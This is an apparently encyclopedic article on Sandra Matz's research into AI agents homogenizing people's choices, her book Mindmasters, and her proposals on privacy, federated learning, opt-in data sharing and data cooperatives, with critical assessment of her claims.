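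**Study 1** used myPersonality records from 2012 or earlier for 1,000 American Facebook users. The researchers randomly sorted 100 pages that each person followed into 50 pairs and asked GPT-4o to pick one page from each pair. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalized agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile based on their posts. For the human baseline, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random.

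The study simulated delegation. Its users had never chosen between the paired pages or had an agent choose for them. Columbia Business School reported that "people who rely on AI agents" make more similar and less varied decisions, but the study had not observed any such people.

**Study 2** compared agents' choices with people's real choices. The researchers asked 348 people to share their ChatGPT histories, and GPT-5.2 used these to write a short profile of each person. Participants then browsed catalogs of 150 movies, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked 10 to 15 items from each, making 12,097 choices in all. Agents running on GPT-5-mini picked the same number of items from the same catalogs, with or without the person's profile. The team had no personality data for these items, so it measured psychological diversity by how much the items' descriptions differed in meaning.

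The table shows how far the agents' choices were from each study's human baseline, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less distinctive or less diverse choices.

| Measure | Study 1: generic | Study 1: personalized | Study 2: generic | Study 2: personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −0.02 (not significant) |
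| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Generic agents favored popular items in both studies, and the effect was very large in Study 2. Personalized agents slightly narrowed psychological diversity in both. In Study 2, they also made choices more distinctive than people's own, the opposite of the result in Study 1. Matz and colleagues say in their abstract that Study 2 "replicates these patterns", but only three of the six results go in the same direction in both studies.

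The choice of baseline may explain part of the reversal. Study 2 also included random picks from the catalogs, and personalized agents again reduced distinctiveness relative to those, by 0.24 standard deviations. The participants' own choices were 0.98 standard deviations below random, because people like popular movies too. An agent can therefore appear to make someone more conventional when its picks are compared with random ones, but less conventional when they are compared with the person's own. Study 1 drew its random picks from pages each user already followed, but that did not establish which page the user would have preferred.

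The results also depended on how the agent worked. A generic agent that picked all its items at once chose a wider range of genres than people did, but one that picked them one at a time chose a much narrower range. Agents given a participant's actual choices from a catalog, instead of a profile from ChatGPT, tended to pick a less varied set. But those agents had to choose from the items the participant had passed over, so their task was not quite the same.

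No participant in Study 2 received an agent's picks, and the researchers came closest to observing AI's influence on people by varying the order of items in the catalogs. Some participants saw the items in random order, some in an order based on ChatGPT's prediction of what most people would like, and some in an order ChatGPT had tailored to them. People who saw the tailored order chose slightly more popular items than those who saw a random one. Otherwise, the order made no significant difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were.

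## Mindmasters and her public views on data and AI

Matz brought much of her research together in *Mindmasters*, which Harvard Business Review Press published in January 2025. She begins with what computers can infer from digital footprints, then considers what companies and governments can do with that knowledge, and ends with how societies should govern data. Reviewing the book on a business-book blog, Morris quotes her asking whether readers should be scared or elated. Matz argues that they should be both.

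### The village

Matz grew up in a small wine-growing village in Germany, where the neighbors knew almost everything about her. According to a Columbia Business School report on one of her talks, this knowledge gave them influence over her life that she could not control. She argues that everyone online now has "digital neighbors", the companies and algorithms that collect people's data and use it to sway their choices.

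The comparison explains why she does not see being known as purely a threat, since the neighbors who gossiped about her also helped her. It also leads to her remedies. Matz (2025), in *The Case for Privacy by Design*, an article adapted from the book, writes that the villagers had to observe her to help her, and that she could not ask them to forget what they had learned. But she argues that software can help people without anyone else keeping their data.

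Observation is more one-sided online than in a village, though. Matz could watch her neighbors too, while Facebook users have little idea what the company has inferred about them.

### What the data reveal

In *What Your Digital Footprint Says About You*, an interview for Columbia's alumni magazine (Cox, 2025), Matz says that people leave two kinds of digital footprint. "Identity claims" are signals they send on purpose, such as posts and playlists. "Behavioral residue" is what they leave without thinking, such as card payments, searches and phone location data. People have much less control over the residue. Matz says there is always someone at her talks who feels safe because they avoid social media, and she reminds them that they still carry a phone and a credit card.

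Some links between data and personality are obvious, such as extraverts spending more in bars, but others surprised Matz. In *The psychology of data*, a Rotman Visiting Experts podcast from the University of Toronto's business school, she said she had expected people who often write "I" and "me" to be narcissists, but that the habit turned out to indicate emotional distress.

She also described a study by her Cambridge colleagues in which a computer model, using only Facebook Likes, judged people's personalities better than their friends, relatives and co-workers did. Only spouses were more accurate. Matz said a current algorithm with more data would probably outperform spouses too, but she cited no study that had tested this.

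### Help and harm

One of the good uses Matz describes is helping people save. She and her team worked with a financial technology company that helps people on low incomes put money aside. They predicted customers' personalities and matched the reasons they gave for saving to each personality. Agreeable customers, for instance, read that savings would help them protect the people they love. According to Matz, the messages helped people save more.

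She compared this project with the 2017 beauty campaign and said the tailored ads had made women click more often and buy more. The published results, however, showed no difference in clicks.

Matz also thinks phones could provide an early warning of depression, for example by detecting that someone is staying home more than usual. She says this would not be a diagnosis, and that even a false alarm would give people a chance to seek support. But a false alarm can also frighten someone, and the record of it would be the kind of sensitive information she does not want companies to hold. The method may not be very reliable either. Columbia Business School lists an article about her research called "GPS Accurately Tracks Your Whereabouts, but Predicting Your Depression Is Much Harder".

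The harms Matz describes in *Mindmasters* often come from the same inferences as the benefits. According to a 2024 review in the book-trade magazine *Publishers Weekly*, she suggests that banks might refuse loans to agreeable people, who default more often than average. A bank could therefore turn customers away because of the same trait that helped her team encourage saving. She also suggests that insurers might aim ads at anxious people.

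Some people reply that they have nothing to hide. Matz considers this a privileged position, and a risky one because circumstances change. "Data is permanent, but leadership isn't," she told the audience at Columbia. Location data became more dangerous for some American women after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, because records of travel to another state for an abortion could become evidence against them. In the book she also discusses how the Nazis used existing records to identify Jews.

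Her most unusual proposal for doing good is "echo-chamber hopping". Facebook knows what a fifty-year-old Republican farmer in Ohio sees, so it could offer other users an "explorer mode" that showed them his feed. Cox doubted that many people would choose something so uncomfortable. Matz agreed that people would not use it often, but said she would like the option. She also conceded that it could cause disgust instead of empathy, and said she had been thinking about designs that focus more on the person than on the political topic.

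### Why she does not leave privacy to users

Matz has become less hopeful about transparency. In May 2017, AIwire (2017) reported on a talk in which she stressed the good that digital psychometrics could do and discussed the need for transparency. She still thinks transparency and data education are necessary, but no longer thinks they are enough. She says that reading every app's terms and checking every permission would be a full-time job, and that technology moves so fast that even she cannot keep up. She told Cox that when her baby is crying and she needs to find something online, she clicks "accept all".

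She therefore wants rules and technologies that protect people who are busy or distracted.

### Making data sharing opt-in

Many services use people's data unless they object, and some turn away anyone who refuses. Matz suggests that the law could instead require companies to get people's agreement before using their personal data.

She expects such a rule to improve products, an argument she summarizes as "no value, no data". Every Instagram user, for example, would start with a generic feed. To get a user's data, the company would have to show that a personalized feed was much better, and a disappointed user could withdraw permission or move to a competitor.

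This is also her answer to technology companies that say less data would mean lower quality. She argues that users cannot check that claim today because they have no generic version to compare with the personalized one. She is right about the missing comparison, but that does not show that quality would stay the same with less data. Recommendation systems learn from large numbers of people, and if most users never changed the default, those who opted in might get worse recommendations as well.

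Websites already ask for consent to cookies, and people give it to make the question go away. Matz herself habitually clicks "accept all". An opt-in law would work only if it also stopped companies from pestering users until they agreed or shutting out those who declined.

### Keeping data on the phone

Matz told Cox that she found a technical solution more promising, because people would not have to trust a company to leave their data alone. Privacy by design means building data protection into a product from the start, and her main example is federated learning, a method of training a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place. She explains it with Netflix as a hypothetical case:

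1. Netflix sends its recommendation model to a user's phone or laptop.
2. The device updates the model with the user's viewing history and recommends shows.
3. The device encrypts the updated model and sends it back, but keeps the viewing history.
4. Netflix uses what the model has learned to improve recommendations for everyone.

According to Matz, Apple already trains its voice assistant Siri in this way. She suggests that governments could require companies that have many users or handle sensitive data to use such methods. Companies might also benefit, since a large store of personal data attracts thieves and a security breach is expensive.

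In the article adapted from her book, Matz overstates the case when she calls federated learning "inherently trustworthy". The model that goes back to the company has been updated with the user's data, so it may contain some information about that person unless the company adds further safeguards. She was more careful with Cox, saying that the data was "somewhat protected".

Federated learning also protects privacy better than it prevents manipulation. A model on someone's phone could still infer that its owner is anxious and show them an insurance ad chosen to suit, even if the company never sees the data behind that choice.

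### Data co-ops

Matz uses an example from her village to explain her proposal for collective data management. Her family grew too few grapes to make wine or get a good price from the big wineries. Like most families in the area, they belonged to a winemakers' cooperative, which pooled the harvests and used the proceeds to buy equipment and hire experts. In *An Excerpt from Mindmasters*, Matz argues that personal data is similar. One medical record reveals nothing about the risk factors for a disease, but a large collection might.

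A data co-op would belong to its members, who would decide which data to share and help govern the organization. It would have a fiduciary duty to them, meaning a legal obligation to act in their best interests. Some co-ops might do research, while others might help members sell their data on better terms. Matz expects co-ops to be early users of federated learning because, unlike Facebook, they would not profit from seeing as much data as possible.

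Matz became pregnant as she started writing *Mindmasters*, and found the contradictory pregnancy advice maddening. She imagines a co-op in which expectant mothers around the world pool their genetic and biometric data and information about their own and their babies' health. The co-op could look for new risk factors and send each member predictions about her own pregnancy. Matz says she would have joined "in a heartbeat". She has also pointed to an existing co-op, MIDATA in Switzerland, whose members give medical researchers access to selected data.

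Both small and large co-ops have drawbacks. Matz writes of "small communities of like-minded people", but she also says that 20 million allies would force the big companies to take a co-op's members seriously. Members could run a small co-op themselves, but it might have too few cases to study a rare complication and little bargaining power. A co-op of 20 million would need professional managers, and members with no time to read an app's terms would have little time to supervise them. The fiduciary duty is meant to make up for this lack of supervision, but someone would still have to notice a breach and enforce the duty.

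It is not always clear who owns the data either. In another of her examples, teachers form a co-op to pool data on their classrooms and student performance and find out which methods work. Much of that data is about the students, who would not be members.

### Antitrust and the reviewers

Matz also suggests breaking up large technology companies and enforcing stricter antitrust laws. She told Cox in 2025 that she had grown more optimistic about this because policymakers were beginning to see its importance. Opponents argue that smaller companies would lack the data they need to innovate. Matz answered that nobody knows whether this is true, and that constraints can push companies to innovate in other ways. Her answer gives a fair reason to doubt the prediction, but she offered no evidence that a breakup would be harmless.

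Reviewers liked the book. Publishers Weekly called it "eye-opening" and found it unsettling. TD Magazine's *Protect Yourself* (2025), a review for training and staff development professionals, praised it as easy to digest and its recommendations as thoughtful. Morris wrote that any one of its three parts was worth several times the price. None of the three asked whether the remedies would work or who would pay for them, but Cox asked tougher questions.

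### Warnings that AI makes people boring

In the interview with Cox, Matz worried that AI could make a different James Bond film for every viewer, so that people would enjoy their own versions but have nothing in common to discuss. A few months later she warned that AI would steer everyone toward the same things. The two concerns are compatible because she thinks generic AI makes people more alike, while personalized AI makes each person narrower.

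Matz set out the newer concern in a Salon op-ed, *AI is turning you basic*. Columbia Business School's *AI Is Turning You Basic* (2025) linked the op-ed to her study of AI agents. The op-ed includes two informal trials with flavors from the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins. In one, she and her colleagues asked ChatGPT to recommend a flavor 100 times, posing as a different customer each time. ChatGPT named one of the two most popular flavors, Pralines 'N Cream or Mint Chocolate Chip, 96 times.

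In the other trial, they set up an assistant for an imaginary customer who had chosen Nutty Coconut 70% of the time and three other flavors 10% of the time each. They asked it to make the next 100 choices, and it picked Nutty Coconut every time.

A system might do this to match the customer's choices as often as possible. If the customer keeps choosing in the same proportions, an assistant that always picks Nutty Coconut will match the customer's own choice 70% of the time, while one that copies the customer's mix will match it only 52% of the time (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). The most accurate strategy therefore removes all the variety. In the op-ed, Matz describes this as a trade-off between exploitation (sticking with what has worked) and exploration (trying something new that might be better).

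She proposes giving users a dial with settings from "Spot on" through "Me with a twist" to "Wild card". She thinks asking AI for something adventurous usually produces another safe choice, so developers would also have to reward sensible risks during training, and users would have to reward them in their feedback. In its article on the agents study, Columbia Business School reported her simpler idea of building some randomness into agents and said she wants diversity to be a design goal alongside privacy and fairness. Randomness would add variety, but it would also produce more bad suggestions than the informed risks she recommends in the op-ed.

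In the CBS News article *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* (June 30, 2026), Matz said that a large language model predicts the most likely next word, which is "by definition" average, and that this "homogenizes decisions". This is a simplification, because the most likely word is not an average and chatbots often choose among several likely words.

Her public claims also go further than her evidence. In the agents study, no participant experienced the results of an agent's choices. In one of its two experiments, the personalized agents chose more distinctive items than people chose for themselves.

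In these articles and interviews, Matz calls for regulation of personal data and the power of large companies. She does not discuss safety tests for AI models or the risk of losing control of them.

### Talks, podcasts and advice

Matz promoted the book widely in early 2025. Metacast's *Mindmasters with Sandra Matz* (2025) lists a 31-minute podcast episode from January 7 and introduces her as co-director of Columbia's Center for Advanced Technology and Human Performance. The Shorenstein Center's *Mindmasters* (2025) advertised an online talk she gave to a student group on March 10. She has also appeared on NPR's *The Pulse* and *The Jordan Harbinger Show*. In *The Nosy Neighbor is Your Web Browser*, Matz condensed the book into five ideas and recorded an audio version.

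She also speaks to business audiences. The WIE Suite's *Professor Sandra Matz Explores the Intersection of Psychology, Data Science, and Technology* summarizes her talk on uses such as personalized education and the risks of manipulation and lost privacy. Her faculty page mentions consulting and work with policymakers, but names no clients or governments.

On the Rotman podcast, Matz advised companies to do more than the law requires. She recommended that they show customers the inferences made about them and let customers correct any errors, which would build trust and make the predictions more accurate. She also recommended the "Evil Steve test", a thought experiment she attributed to Apple. Before collecting sensitive data, a company's staff imagine that a new chief executive will take over tomorrow and try to use the data to hurt customers. If that makes them uncomfortable about having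 the data, they should redesign the product.
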